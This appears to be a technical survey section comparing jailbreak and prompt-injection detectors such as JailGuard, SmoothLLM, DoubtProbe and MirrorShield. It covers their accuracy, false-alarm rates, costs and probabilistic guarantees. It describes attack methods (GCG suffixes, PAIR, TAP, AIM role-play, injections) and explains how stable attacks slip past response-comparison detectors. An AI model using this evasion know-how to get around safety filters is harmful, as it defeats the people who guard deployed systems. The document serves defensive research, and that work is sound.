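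Comparing whole responses instead of verdicts matters more, because it lets JailGuard detect prompt injections without knowing what the attacker wants. In the spam example, the response changed completely when a variant disrupted the injected instruction, and the divergence was 1.12. The drawback is that some harmless requests, such as asking for group chat names, have many good answers, so their responses can diverge too.

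### Making the variants

Four of JailGuard's text mutators work on characters. One inserts punctuation, one deletes characters at random, one inserts the string "[Mask]", and one overwrites characters with that string. A fifth mutator replaces words with synonyms, and a sixth translates the prompt into a random language and back. The last two are targeted versions of the "[Mask]" insertion and replacement.

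Zhang and colleagues illustrate the mutators with a jailbreak in which the model plays AIM, an amoral chatbot invented by Machiavelli. The synonym mutator changes "hypothetical story" to "supposititious fib". Back-translation turns "amoral chatbot" into "pool chatbot" and drops the "can't" from an instruction forbidding AIM to say that it can't do something. By the standards of the previous section, back-translation is a poor mutator. Such damage helps when the prompt is an attack, but the same mutator also has to handle harmless prompts. Back-translation let through only 79% of harmless prompts, and synonym replacement 72%.

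The targeted mutators are meant to concentrate changes where an attack is likely to be. They rely on the observation that role-play jailbreaks repeat certain words. The AIM prompt contains "AIM" 19 times and "Niccolo" eight times, which would be unusual in an ordinary question. The software counts how often each word occurs in the prompt, scores each sentence by adding up its words' counts, and picks the three sentences with the highest scores. It then inserts or overwrites text in those sentences at five times the usual rate. Because the score is a sum, longer sentences also tend to score higher.

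Random insertion usually acts on each character with a probability of 0.005. "What time does the library open?" has 32 characters, so about 85% of its variants would be identical to the original (0.995³² ≈ 0.85). A jailbreak template of 2,000 characters would receive about ten insertions in each variant. Attacks may therefore seem fragile under random insertion partly because they are long, and a long harmless prompt, such as a pasted contract, would have less protection against being wrongly flagged than a short question.

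No single mutator was best against every attack. Inserting punctuation barely affected long role-play templates. Back-translation exposed about 90% of the template attacks, and substituting synonyms exposed 97% of those from TAP, a method in which a language model keeps rewriting a request until it works. Zhang and colleagues therefore used an optimisation program to find a mixture of mutators. For each variant, JailGuard picks punctuation insertion with probability 0.24, targeted insertion with probability 0.52, or translation with probability 0.24. A typical batch of eight has two variants made by punctuation insertion, four by targeted insertion and two by translation.

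### How well it worked on GPT-3.5

To test the detector on text, Zhang and colleagues collected 4,000 attacks that had succeeded against a late-2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Half were jailbreaks from seven methods, and half were prompt injections from five. For the jailbreaks, they scored the model's responses from 1 to 5 and kept only those with a 5, meaning that the model had fully complied. Two of the researchers then checked each one by hand. Only two of the 300 prompts from DeepInception, a method that nests stories inside stories, remained. They also used 6,000 harmless prompts from public collections of instructions, including factual questions, logic puzzles and role-play.

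JailGuard classified 86.14% of the prompts correctly. It caught 3,444 of the 4,000 attacks, a recall of 86.10%, and wrongly flagged roughly 830 harmless prompts. Because 60% of the prompts were harmless, a detector that flagged nothing would have been 60% accurate. The most accurate rival method, a version of SmoothLLM that changes random characters, had an accuracy of 74.33% and a recall of 44.98%. Two other methods had higher recall than JailGuard, but one let through only 62% of the harmless prompts and the other about 6%.

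These results are somewhat optimistic because Zhang and colleagues chose the mixture and the threshold using 70% of the prompts, then reported accuracy on the whole set. With so few settings to adjust and thousands of prompts, they can't have fitted individual prompts closely. But the settings may suit these 12 attack methods better than new ones, and they recommend retuning them for each system.

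The ablation, in which they swapped out one part of the system at a time, helps to locate the source of the improvement:

| Source of the variants | How the system decides | Accuracy | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailGuard's mixture | Divergence | 86.14% | 86.10% |
| JailGuard's mixture | Vote among responses, then refusal phrases | 73.82% | 41.80% |
| JailGuard's mixture | Refusal phrases in one random response | 72.64% | 40.45% |
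| SmoothLLM's insertions | Divergence | 79.61% | 83.20% |
| SmoothLLM's character changes | Divergence | 72.32% | 84.48% |
| SmoothLLM's character changes | Vote among responses, then refusal phrases | 74.33% | 44.98% |

With the same variants, divergence found twice as many attacks as a vote based on refusal phrases. This ablation shows clearly that refusal phrases are the wrong thing to look for in an injection, but it is much weaker evidence that divergence beats a vote on jailbreaks. Half the attacks were injections, and when changing an injection makes it fail, the model usually does its original job without a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry". The vote caught 1,672 attacks, and if nearly all of them were jailbreaks, it caught over 80% of the jailbreaks.

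Divergence only works well with gentle mutators. When it replaced the vote on SmoothLLM's character changes (last two rows), recall nearly doubled but accuracy fell slightly, because these changes were rough enough to alter the responses to harmless prompts too.

Counting disagreement does help on some individual jailbreaks. In one of the paper's cases, a role-play attack still worked in seven of SmoothLLM's eight copies, so SmoothLLM followed the majority and let the prompt through. JailGuard flagged the same attack. Zhang and colleagues point out that it can do so even if the attack fails on only one variant, provided that the refusal differs enough from the other responses.

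### Attacks that work in every variant

Like any detector that only compares responses, JailGuard misses an attack that succeeds on all eight variants. If the model answers "not spam" eight times, every divergence is 0, so lowering the threshold doesn't help.

One of the attacks that JailGuard missed, and that SmoothLLM also missed, came from TAP. The prompt is a request, on behalf of a story writer, for ways a character could take valuable items across a border without arousing suspicion. This request is close to the boundary of what the model will answer and contains no trick for a mutator to break, so adding a misspelling or translating it into French and back leaves it just as persuasive.

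How often this happens depends on the single-copy refusal probability α, which is the chance that the model refuses one randomly changed copy of an attack. Suppose that the copies are independent and that any mixture of refusals and compliant answers sets off the alarm. Eight refusals also set it off, so the attack escapes only if the model complies with all eight copies, which has probability (1 − α)⁸. The attack escapes 0.4% of the time at α = 0.5, 43% at α = 0.1, and 92% at α = 0.01. Real escape rates should be higher, since one refusal among eight responses doesn't always push the divergence over the threshold.

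Compliant answers can also differ from each other. Eight replies to the smuggling request might describe eight different plots, and JailGuard could then flag the attack for the same reason it flags a request for group names. Such a detection would be accidental, and an attacker could make it less likely by asking for a short answer in a fixed format.

Stable attacks were uncommon in the GPT-3.5 test. Zhang and colleagues found that most of JailGuard's errors came from an unlucky draw of mutators, and that at least one of the three mutators, used alone, would have given the right answer. If JailGuard had always picked that mutator, its accuracy would have been 95.89%. So at most 411 of the 10,000 prompts would have been misclassified no matter which mutator it used, and some of those were harmless. But nobody had selected the attacks for stability. The methods that produced them search until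 a prompt works once, which tends to find fragile prompts.

### Comparing responses with known refusals

One way to avoid the blind spot is to compare each response with a fixed reference, so that it doesn't matter whether the responses agree with each other. *NegBLEURT Forest* (Sleem, Francois and colleagues, 2025) uses about 50 typical refusals as the reference. Its relation is that a response to a harmful prompt should resemble these refusals, however the prompt is worded.

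They first tested whether disagreement among responses reveals a jailbreak. They took 161 harmful prompts, labelled by hand according to whether each had succeeded, and changed between 1% and 25% of the text. For each set of ten responses, they calculated the average similarity of every response to the other nine and kept the highest average. With cosine similarity, the scores of successful and failed attacks overlapped so much that they were of little use. NegBLEURT, a model that scores how far two texts agree and is especially sensitive to negation, worked better, though the scores still overlapped when the changes were heavy.

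This result is relevant to JailGuard too, although JailGuard used a different kind of vector. Its vectors for "I can help you with that" and "I can't help you with that" are likely to be close, because the two sentences share almost all their words and an average over words ignores their order. Real refusals are usually longer and more distinctive, which may be why JailGuard worked as well as it did.

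The NegBLEURT Forest detector picks out the sentence in the response that sounds most like a refusal or an apology and compares it with stored refusals, using both NegBLEURT scores and vectors. An isolation forest then repeatedly splits the stored refusals and the new response at random to find the item that is easiest to separate from the rest. If that item is the new response, the detector reports a jailbreak. Sleem and colleagues present this as a method without a threshold, but they set the number of outliers to exactly one, which works much like a threshold.

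NegBLEURT Forest classified the 161 prompts with 89.4% accuracy on Llama 2 7B and 90.1% on Gemma 2 9B, and it caught every successful attack. A SmoothLLM-style classifier did better on Gemma, with 98.8%, but dropped to 60.3% when a quarter of each prompt was scrambled. NegBLEURT Forest scored 87.6% on the scrambled prompts.

The test contained no harmless prompts. On ordinary traffic, the method would presumably flag every question that the model answered, because a pancake recipe is as unlike a refusal as instructions for a bomb are. The method is useful for checking whether a known attack succeeded, which researchers often need to do, but it can't identify which prompts are attacks.

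Sleem and colleagues also ran JailGuard on their prompts. Its recall was only 8.1% with Llama (6 of 74 successful attacks) and 41.5% with Gemma (27 of 65). These prompts may have been more stable than those in the GPT-3.5 test, because the researchers had found many supposedly successful jailbreaks in public collections to be unreliable and had checked their own by hand. If so, the low recall is what we would expect from the blind spot.

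Another possible explanation is that the rerun left out JailGuard's rule of flagging any prompt whose variants are all refused, or used different refusal phrases. The reported rates imply that JailGuard flagged only three of the 87 prompts that had failed against Llama, even though most variants of a failed attack should also be refused. Sleem and colleagues themselves say that unclear details and thresholds make JailGuard hard to reproduce. The comparison suggests that 86% may not carry over to other models, but it doesn't give a reliable figure for them.

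### Running the same prompt again

The simplest relation is that a model should give the same verdict when it receives the same prompt twice. In *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection in Large Language Models*, Luo and Gowda (2026) tested this by running requests from JailbreakBench, a public test collection, up to five times each on four small models. They counted a request as successful if any response to it was harmful.

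More runs revealed more harmful responses, so a test with only one response understates how vulnerable a model is. Most of the increase came by the third run, and Luo and Gowda recommend about three. That may be too few for a model that rarely complies. If a prompt gets a harmful answer one time in ten, the chance of seeing one is 10% with one run, 27% with three and 41% with five.

They also tried two detectors on the responses. One was a simplified version of the NegBLEURT method, which looked for inconsistency between runs, and the other was a classifier based on word frequencies. The NegBLEURT version found more of the harmful responses but raised many false alarms, because harmless responses also vary. Given one harmful and one safe response, the classifier ranked the harmful one higher about 70% of the time for DistilGPT-2 and 67% for Gemma. It had mostly learned to recognise the style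 of a tutorial. None of its 50 strongest signs of a jailbreak referred to anything harmful, and about a third were phrases like "start by" and "here are". It could therefore flag a polite refusal that ended with a list of helplines.

These findings come from small samples. Three runs per request produced only 16 successful responses from DistilGPT-2 and four from Gemma, as judged by simple automatic rules. DistilGPT-2 is also a small text-completion model with no safety training to get past. The general point about repeated runs is sound, since it follows from randomness in the output, but we can't infer from this study how well inconsistency would detect attacks on a modern chatbot.

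Reruns are most useful as a baseline for a detector like JailGuard, as they were in the LLMorph experiments. Only the divergence beyond what eight unchanged copies of the prompt produce is due to the mutators.

### Looking at the request or inside the model

Two detectors from 2026 avoid comparing responses altogether. They can therefore, at least in principle, catch an attack that works every time.

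*DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a request keeps its content after being split into parts and rebuilt from them. One language model converts the request Q into a structured list S of its parts. Given only this list, a second model writes a new request Q̂. A third model compares the versions to find missing content. The relation is that Q̂ should include everything requested in Q.

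A request for a two-line birthday message to an aunt who likes gardening should be rebuilt intact, since its task, length, recipient and detail are all easy to list. An attack may lose some of its content. For example, CodeAttack, one of the test collections, hides the words of a harmful request in Python code that the model has to complete. The list might include the programming task but omit the hidden words, making the rebuilt request vaguer than the original.

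Yin and colleagues support this with a short argument. If two requests differ in some important respect but produce the same list, no procedure that works only from the list can restore what was different about each. The argument is correct and explains why the second model must not see the original request, but it doesn't show that attacks lose more than harmless requests do. Whether they do is an empirical question, as is the fragility of attacks that JailGuard relies on.

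The full system also has a branch that simply asks a model whether the original request is unsafe, and it blocks the request if either branch objects. To test it, Yin and colleagues used nine sets of attacks on the model Qwen2.5 72B and measured the attack success rate, the share of attack prompts that obtain the forbidden response. They also ran each branch separately:

| Attacks | No defence | Rebuilding only | Safety question only | Both |
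|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAttack | 15.2% | 0.4% | 8.7% | 0.1% |
| PAIR (rewritten by a language model) | 45.1% | 34.2% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| DAN (role-play templates) | 42.8% | 42.3% | 32.6% | 24.9% |
| Average of all nine sets | 23.7% | 10.8% | 6.0% | 3.3% |

Rebuilding the request worked very well against code but did almost nothing against role-play. A role-play prompt is ordinary English, so a model can list its parts and rebuild it from them without losing anything. The direct question accounted for most of the overall improvement, but it is not a metamorphic test, so DoubtProbe's average is weak evidence of how well the relation works.

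The system refused only 2.2% of 805 everyday instructions and 1.6% of 775 harmless requests that look suspicious. Results were similar when Yin and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B instead. The average attack success rate was 4.4%, but refusals of harmless requests rose to 4.6%. When automated attackers could revise their prompts against the defence, the most successful of three methods achieved 22 of 100 harmful goals.

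*MirrorShield* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks at what happens inside the model. It generates "mirrors" of each prompt, which are harmless sentences with the same length and grammatical structure but different content. A mirror of "He makes a cake" might be "She reads a book". The relation is that the model should process a harmless prompt in much the same way as its mirrors.

To measure this they use attention, the set of weights that a language model gives to the other words when it processes each word. If the weights for word i are aᵢ₁, aᵢ₂ and so on, their entropy is Hᵢ = −Σⱼ aᵢⱼ log aᵢⱼ. It is low when the model concentrates on a few words and high when it spreads its attention widely. For a prompt p with mirrors m₁ and m₂, the score is

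|H(m₁) − H(m₂)| / |H(p) − H(m₁)|,

where each difference is an average over the words. If p is harmless, it should differ from a mirror about as much as two mirrors differ from each other, so the score should be near 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the mirrors differ by 0.10. A prompt that differs from the first mirror by 0.11 scores 0.91 and passes, and one that differs by 0.40 scores 0.25. Below a threshold of about 0.8, MirrorShield treats the prompt as risky and has the model simplify and re-examine it before answering.

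Averaging over words is important because the two differences could easily be unequal by chance for any single word. The score should therefore be noisier for short prompts.

Pu and colleagues tested ten kinds of attack on three models. The average attack success rate fell from 31.5% to 0.6% on Llama 2, from 73.4% to 3.6% on Vicuna, and from 72.7% to 2.2% on Mistral. The best competing method, which changes how the model selects each word, reduced the rates to 1.9%, 8.3% and 4.2%. Llama 2's quality score on a standard set of harmless instructions dropped only from 69.6% to 68.6%.

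The evidence that the score itself separates attacks from harmless prompts is weaker. It comes mainly from a test on 100 prompts of each kind. The detector was 97% accurate at the best threshold, but the researchers chose that threshold using the same prompts. Accuracy fell to 75% when they raised the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9.

The method also depends heavily on how closely the mirrors match the prompt. When mirrors no longer had to match the prompt's length, attack success rates returned exactly to their undefended levels, because the calculation compares the texts word by word. Without the grammar requirement, one type of attack on Vicuna succeeded 54% of the time, compared with 2% for the full system and 61% with no defence. Long prompts that mix code, quotations and several languages would be hard to mirror this closely. MirrorShield also reads attention weights, so only someone who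 runs the model can use it. Developers who use a commercial model through its public interface see only the responses, and need a method like JailGuard or DoubtProbe.

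## Setting the threshold and counting false alarms

JailGuard flags a prompt if the divergence between any two responses reaches 0.02. A lower threshold would catch more attacks but also flag more harmless prompts. The best setting depends on how common attacks are and how much damage missed attacks and false alarms do, and a defender can't learn either from a test collection.

### Choosing the threshold

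Zhang and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.001 to 1 on 70% of their prompts. Accuracy rose steeply with the threshold and then fell slowly. Most text mutators did best between 0.01 and 0.05, and accuracy was still around 80% at 0.1. Some of their examples suggest why the exact value matters little. A role-play jailbreak had a divergence of 0.22, while a harmless request for code that displays a fake chat had divergences between 0.002 and 0.013.

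But the accuracy curve can stay flat while the kind of error changes greatly. Since 40% of the prompts were attacks, a detector with 80% accuracy could be catching every attack and flagging a third of the harmless prompts, or missing half the attacks and flagging no harmless prompts.

Maximizing accuracy also sets a trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms. At the most accurate threshold, a slight increase releases as many harmless prompts as attacks, but only for the mix of prompts in the test. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, the same increase releases about 666 harmless prompts for each extra attack (999/1 divided by 6,000/4,000). A threshold chosen for accuracy on this collection therefore suits a defender who considers one missed attack as bad as 666 false alarms. That may be reasonable for a model that could help somebody make a weapon, but probably not for one that answers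 questions about parcel deliveries.

A more practical method is to decide how many false alarms users will tolerate, set the threshold to meet that limit on harmless traffic, and then measure how many attacks the detector catches. With 10,000 harmless prompts and a limit of 0.1%, the threshold goes just above the eleventh-highest score.

### Why more variants can make the detector worse

On a sample of 1,000 text prompts, Zhang and colleagues raised the number of variants from 2 to 32. Recall rose from 66.25% to 100%, but accuracy for most mutators peaked at 6 to 14 variants and then fell.

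A single pair of responses can flag a prompt if the two differ enough, and the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of variants. Two variants give one pair, eight give 28, and 32 give 496. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a user asks whether Antarctica is at the North or South Pole. Over 70% of the variants got the same plain answer, but in a larger batch a few responses gave the same answer in very different words, one of them beginning "Antarctica is in Antarctica". The divergence reached 0.11, more than five times the threshold.

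Suppose a model words its answer oddly for 2% of the variants of a harmless prompt, and a single odd answer triggers the alarm. The chance of a false alarm is then 4% with two variants, 15% with eight and 48% with 32.

JailGuard's formula offsets some of this, because a single odd response has less weight in a larger batch. If the other responses are identical, the odd one raises an alarm when its similarity to them is below about 0.82 in a batch of two, 0.75 in a batch of eight and 0.59 in a batch of 32. The fall in accuracy suggests this offset was too small. Zhang and colleagues seem to have kept the threshold at 0.02 throughout, so the peak at 6 to 14 variants may partly reflect that choice. A designer who changes the number of variants should reset the threshold, and 32 variants with a higher threshold might well beat eight at 0.02.

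The recall figures also suggest that some attacks are much more robust than others. If every attack had the same chance of failing on each variant, and one failure were enough for detection, a recall of 66.25% with two variants would imply almost 99% with eight. However, recall with eight variants was 86.10% on the full collection. The perfect recall with 32 variants probably includes some accidental detections of attacks that worked on every variant.

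### Harmless prompts with many good answers

Zhang and colleagues identify open-ended requests, such as the one for group chat names, as the main cause of false alarms. These prompts trigger false alarms with each of JailGuard's three mutators used alone, so a different random draw of mutators wouldn't help. Gentler mutators wouldn't help either, because the answers would differ even if the prompt stayed the same.

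The false-positive rate therefore depends heavily on what people use the model for. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that JailGuard flags 60% of open-ended requests and 5% of all others. If 16% of the traffic is open-ended, the overall rate is 13.8%, the rate Zhang and colleagues measured on their harmless prompts. In a writing tool where 40% of requests are open-ended, the overall rate would be 27%. Most of the false alarms would also go to the same users, because people who want slogans or plot ideas tend to ask for them repeatedly.

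Zhang and colleagues propose an AI filter that recognises such requests and exempts them from the test. But an attacker can also ask for ten ideas, so the exempted prompts would need another check.

Using reruns of the unchanged prompt as a baseline would let the request for group names pass, but it could double the computation. It would also make the detector less sensitive to attacks phrased as open-ended requests, because answers to such requests vary a lot even when the prompt stays the same.

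### When attacks are rare

JailGuard let through 86.17% of the harmless prompts and flagged the other 13.8% or so. Its precision, the share of flags that were correct, was 80.58% on a collection with one attack for every 1.5 harmless prompts. Zhang and colleagues chose this ratio because harmless prompts outnumber attacks in practice, but for most services the real imbalance must be far greater, which would lower the precision.

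Let π be the share of prompts that are attacks, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. Then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

If 100 of 100,000 prompts are attacks, JailGuard would catch about 86 of them and flag about 13,800 of the 99,900 harmless prompts, assuming the same error rates as in its test. Only 0.62% of its flags, or about one in 160, would be correct, because attacks are rarer in this traffic than in the test.

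Half the flags are correct when false alarms and detected attacks are equal in number, which happens when f = πr/(1 − π). If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, f is 0.086%, or one false alarm for every 1,160 harmless prompts. To reach that rate, JailGuard would have to reduce its false-positive rate by a factor of 160 without losing any recall. The table gives the same calculation for other attack rates.

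| Share of prompts that are attacks | Flags that are correct at JailGuard's measured rates | False-positive rate at which half would be correct |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (the test collection) | 81% | 57% |
| 1 in 10 | 41% | 9.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 5.9% | 0.87% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.62% | 0.086% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.06% | 0.0086% |

The first rows are plausible for a service that sends JailGuard only prompts that another system has already flagged as suspicious. One in ten of those prompts might well be an attack.

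Low precision matters less if a flag has mild consequences. If JailGuard blocked every flagged prompt, a user who sent 20 harmless prompts a day would have a 95% chance each day of having at least one blocked, assuming errors are independent. If a flag only triggered a second check, most users wouldn't notice.

Very low false-positive rates are also hard to demonstrate. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.086%, a tester needs about 3,500 harmless prompts with no false alarms, or more prompts if any false alarms occur. The prompts must also resemble real traffic, which includes requests for group names.

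### The cost of eight variants

Zhang and colleagues report that each variant uses about 450 paid tokens (the word fragments that companies charge for) and takes one to two seconds. Eight variants use 3,600 to 4,000 tokens, which cost about one cent at GPT-3.5 prices. Running all eight at once still takes only one to two seconds but needs more memory. On MiniGPT-4, a model that accepts images, eight variants needed an extra 3.95 GB, about a quarter of what the model used.

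The operator pays this for every prompt, plus the cost of answering the original if it passes. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, a cent per prompt comes to about $12 for each attack caught, not counting the cost of handling the 160 false alarms per attack caught. Long prompts, such as a pasted contract, cost more because the model has to process the text eight extra times.

A first filter that takes little compute would save the most tokens. If it passes 95% of attacks and 5.5% of harmless prompts on to JailGuard, average use falls from 3,600 tokens per prompt to about 200. If JailGuard then flags its usual 13.8% of the harmless prompts that reach it, the overall false-positive rate is 0.76%, and about one flag in ten is correct. The results would probably be worse in practice, because harmless prompts that trigger the filter may also tend to get inconsistent answers from the model. Attacks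 that the filter misses never reach JailGuard, so the filter should have a low threshold.

Zhang and colleagues recommend using four to six variants when money or memory is short, and found that accuracy with four was not much lower than with eight. A system could also run the variants one at a time and stop as soon as two responses differ enough. That would save little, because the system passes most prompts and has to run every variant before it can pass one.

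Comparing verdicts instead of texts reduces false alarms. When Zhang and colleagues tried a vote on refusal phrases with JailGuard's own variants, it had a precision of 85.22% and a recall of 41.80%. These figures imply a false-positive rate of about 4.8%, roughly a third of JailGuard's. The low recall matters less to a defender concerned only with jailbreaks, since most of the missed attacks were probably injections. But even with this lower false-positive rate, if one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct.

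The system may also need fewer variants to reach a verdict. Checking one randomly chosen response for refusal phrases gave almost the same recall and, by the same calculation, a false-positive rate of about 5.9%. That is nearly as good as the vote, with an eighth as many responses. A model also tends to refuse in its first sentence, so the system could cut each response short, although it would then miss later refusals.

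Zhang and colleagues also consider having a smaller model answer the variants. They warn that this may make detection worse, because a small model may lack safety training or give erratic answers to complex prompts.

### How trained classifiers compare

The main alternative is a classifier trained on examples of harmful and harmless text, which can judge a prompt without running the model on altered copies. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 versions of such classifiers and related defences. It classified JailGuard but did not test it. The highest false-positive rates were 8.3% on 805 everyday instructions and 22.1% on 1,000 harmless prompts that look risky. Most of the defences added no more than about half a second of delay. WildGuard, one of the trained classifiers, flagged over 10% of the risky-looking prompts when given only the prompt, but under 5% when also given the response.

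Companies that run classifiers on live traffic report much lower false alarm rates. Anthropic's first system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model.

The successor, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), works in two stages. First, a classifier that uses very little compute scores every exchange based on the model's internal activity. If the score is high enough, a small language model trained as a classifier also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. In a December 2025 trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the first stage sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries.

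The new system used 3.5% as much compute as the previous generation. If the earlier figure of 23.7% applies to that generation, the new system adds less than 1% to the compute needed to run the model. JailGuard's eight variants add roughly 800%.

The flag rate of 0.05% is below the 0.086% that JailGuard would need, and the false-positive rate can't be much higher, because nearly all traffic is harmless. But the classifier covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics, while JailGuard is meant to detect any jailbreak or injection. Attacks involving those topics are presumably very rare, so low precision may be a problem here too. If they made up one query in 100,000 and the classifier caught them all, only 2% of its flags would be correct.

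Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds for earlier versions of their system by limiting false alarms to a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, a public collection of conversations. They then measured how well the system resisted attack.

Anthropic was much more willing to accept false alarms when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately blocks some cybersecurity requests it knows are probably harmless so that it misses fewer dangerous ones, and it made this "safety margin" larger than ever before. After Amazon researchers found a way past the safeguards, a retrained classifier blocked their technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless coding requests.

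Anthropic blocked almost every biology query at launch. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. The founder of a company that routes requests between models told Axios that its users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of such interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

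Fable 5 passes blocked requests to a less capable model, so many users still get an answer. JailGuard could do the same with flagged prompts. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a new classifier, with more detailed rules and new training data, reduced these diversions by about 85% in biology. The new classifier still sends virology and toxicology requests to the weaker model. A designer can retrain a classifier on its false alarms, but can adjust little in a divergence score besides the mutators, the number of variants and the threshold.

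### What a test report should state

Wang and colleagues recommend measuring attack success, false positives, added delay and added memory together. For a detector that compares responses, a useful report would include the following:

- The threshold, the number of variants and the model version, with results on prompts that played no part in choosing the settings.
- Recall for each type of attack, with jailbreaks and injections reported separately.
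- The false-positive rate, with its margin of error, for everyday, risky-looking and open-ended prompts separately. The report should also say what counts as a false positive. Anthropic, for example, lists debugging and log analysis among the uses that its cybersecurity classifiers should not block, but deliberately blocks many low-risk requests that could serve attackers as well as defenders.
- Precision at several plausible attack rates, such as one in 100 and one in 10,000, as well as in the test collection.
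- The false-positive rate when the same harmless prompts are rerun unchanged.
- Tokens, delay and memory per harmless prompt, including long prompts, since harmless prompts account for nearly all of the bill.
- What happens to a flagged prompt: whether the system refuses it, sends it to a weaker model or checks it again.

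## Judging guarantees that come from majority voting

Recall on a test collection describes only the attacks in that collection. Researchers who use majority voting have tried to go further and calculate the chance that their defence will stop an attack. The calculation depends on α, the probability that the model refuses a single copy of the prompt. If α is high, a vote among several copies makes a refusal almost certain, but α is hard to know for an attack that nobody has tried yet.

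### How SmoothLLM decides

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) based *SmoothLLM* on their finding that attacks made by GCG are fragile. GCG is a program that searches for a string of characters, usually gibberish in appearance, to add to the end of a harmful request. It succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna and about half of those to Llama 2, but it usually failed once the researchers had changed a tenth of the characters in the string.

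The defence works as follows:

1. Make N copies of the prompt and change q% of the characters in each. A "swap" replaces characters scattered at random, and a "patch" replaces a run of neighbouring ones. With q = 10, one copy of "What time does the library open?" might read "What tiQe does thz libra9y open?"
2. Run the model on every copy and judge whether each response contains forbidden content.
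3. If more than half of the responses do, return one of them. Otherwise, return one of the others. A tie therefore counts as a refusal.

With swaps and more than six copies, GCG's success rate fell below 1% on both models. PAIR, which produces requests in ordinary English, was harder to stop. With ten copies and q = 5, its success rate fell from 82% to 47% on Vicuna and from 50% to 25% on GPT-4.

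Smoothing makes answers to harmless prompts worse, because the model responds to a garbled copy of the prompt. With patches, q = 5 and 20 copies, Llama 2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

Garbling can also mislead the judge. When the researchers changed 20% of the characters, Llama 2 sometimes replied that the prompt was a series of unrelated words. This reply contained none of the usual refusal phrases, so the judge counted it as a successful attack. A measured value of α therefore depends partly on how well the judge handles confused replies.

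### Deriving the defence probability

Suppose that the model refuses each copy with probability α, independently of the others. The number of refusals then behaves like the number of heads in N tosses of a biased coin. The chance that at least half the copies produce a refusal is

P(defence succeeds) = Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ,

where t runs from N/2 (rounded up) to N, and C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With three copies and α = 0.8, for example, the sum is 0.384 for exactly two refusals plus 0.512 for three, or about 0.90.

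This formula, a binomial tail, holds for any attack and any mutator. To turn it into a guarantee, Robey and colleagues need a value for α, which they get by assuming that the suffix, the string the attacker adds, is k-unstable. This means that the attack fails if k or more of the suffix's characters change, whichever ones they are, and succeeds if fewer do.

Under this assumption, α is the chance that the random changes alter at least k characters of the suffix. Let the prompt have m characters, of which m_S belong to the suffix, and let the defence pick M characters to replace. The chance that exactly i of them lie in the suffix is

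P(X = i) = C(m_S, i) C(m − m_S, M − i) / C(m, M),

and α is the sum of these probabilities from i = k upwards. (The true value is slightly lower, because a randomly chosen replacement is occasionally the same character as before. The full formula allows for this.)

The formula in the paper has C(M, i) where it should have C(m_S, i). This must be a slip, since with it the probabilities don't add up to 1, and anyone who copies the formula will get badly wrong answers.

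The results for two copies are also hard to reconcile with the formula. Two copies let an attack through only if the model complies with both, which has probability (1 − α)². With swaps at q = 10, 13.9% of attacks on Vicuna succeeded, which implies an α of about 0.63 if α is the same for every attack. At that α, eight copies should let through about 13% of attacks, but Robey and colleagues report less than 1% for more than six copies. If their software counted ties as successful attacks in this test, α would be about 0.93, which is consistent with both results.

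### Attacks that weaken gradually

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested whether attacks really stop working at some fixed number of changes. They took 500 harmful requests, ran GCG and PAIR against 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna, and changed more and more characters in the resulting prompts. Attack success didn't drop suddenly to zero. It decayed roughly exponentially and levelled off above zero. For GCG on Llama 2 with swaps, the fitted curve for i changed characters is

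attack success ≈ 0.292 e^(−0.376i) + 0.013.

We would expect an attack's success rate to fall exponentially with the number of changed characters if the attack depends on a few critical characters and each change has the same chance of hitting one. Here that chance would be about 31%. PAIR's success rate fell more slowly and levelled off at a higher value, because its persuasive wording still works despite a few typos.

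They therefore replace the assumption with a weaker one. A suffix is (k, ε)-unstable if, once at least k of its characters have changed, the attack succeeds with probability at most ε. It follows that

α ≥ (1 − ε) P(X ≥ k).

This ignores any attacks that fail after fewer than k changes, so the true α can only be higher.

Their example is an organisation that wants to stop GCG attacks on Llama 2 at least 95% of the time. It accepts an ε of 0.05, and the fitted curve falls below 5% at k = 6. The prompt has 240 characters, the suffix has 100, and SmoothLLM replaces 24. On average ten of the replaced characters lie in the suffix, and the chance that at least six do is 0.978. So α is at least 0.95 × 0.978, or about 0.93. (The formula with the slip would make it less than 0.0001.)

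One copy would therefore refuse about 93% of the time, and a majority of three about 98.6%. Two copies would do better than three, at 99.5%, because a tie counts as a refusal. Kumarappan and Mehrotra say ten copies are usually enough, but under their assumptions that is several times more than the organisation needs.

The organisation might not get 98.6%, because the binomial formula needs the α of a single attack prompt, while the curve gives an average over many prompts. Suppose that after six changes 95 attacks out of 100 always fail and the other five always succeed. The average success rate is 5%, as in the example, but voting can never stop those five, so the defence succeeds at most 95% of the time, however many copies it uses. The 1.3% at which the curve levels off might consist of such attacks, or it might be judging errors. To find out, a tester would have to run many copies of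 each attack and report a separate α for each.

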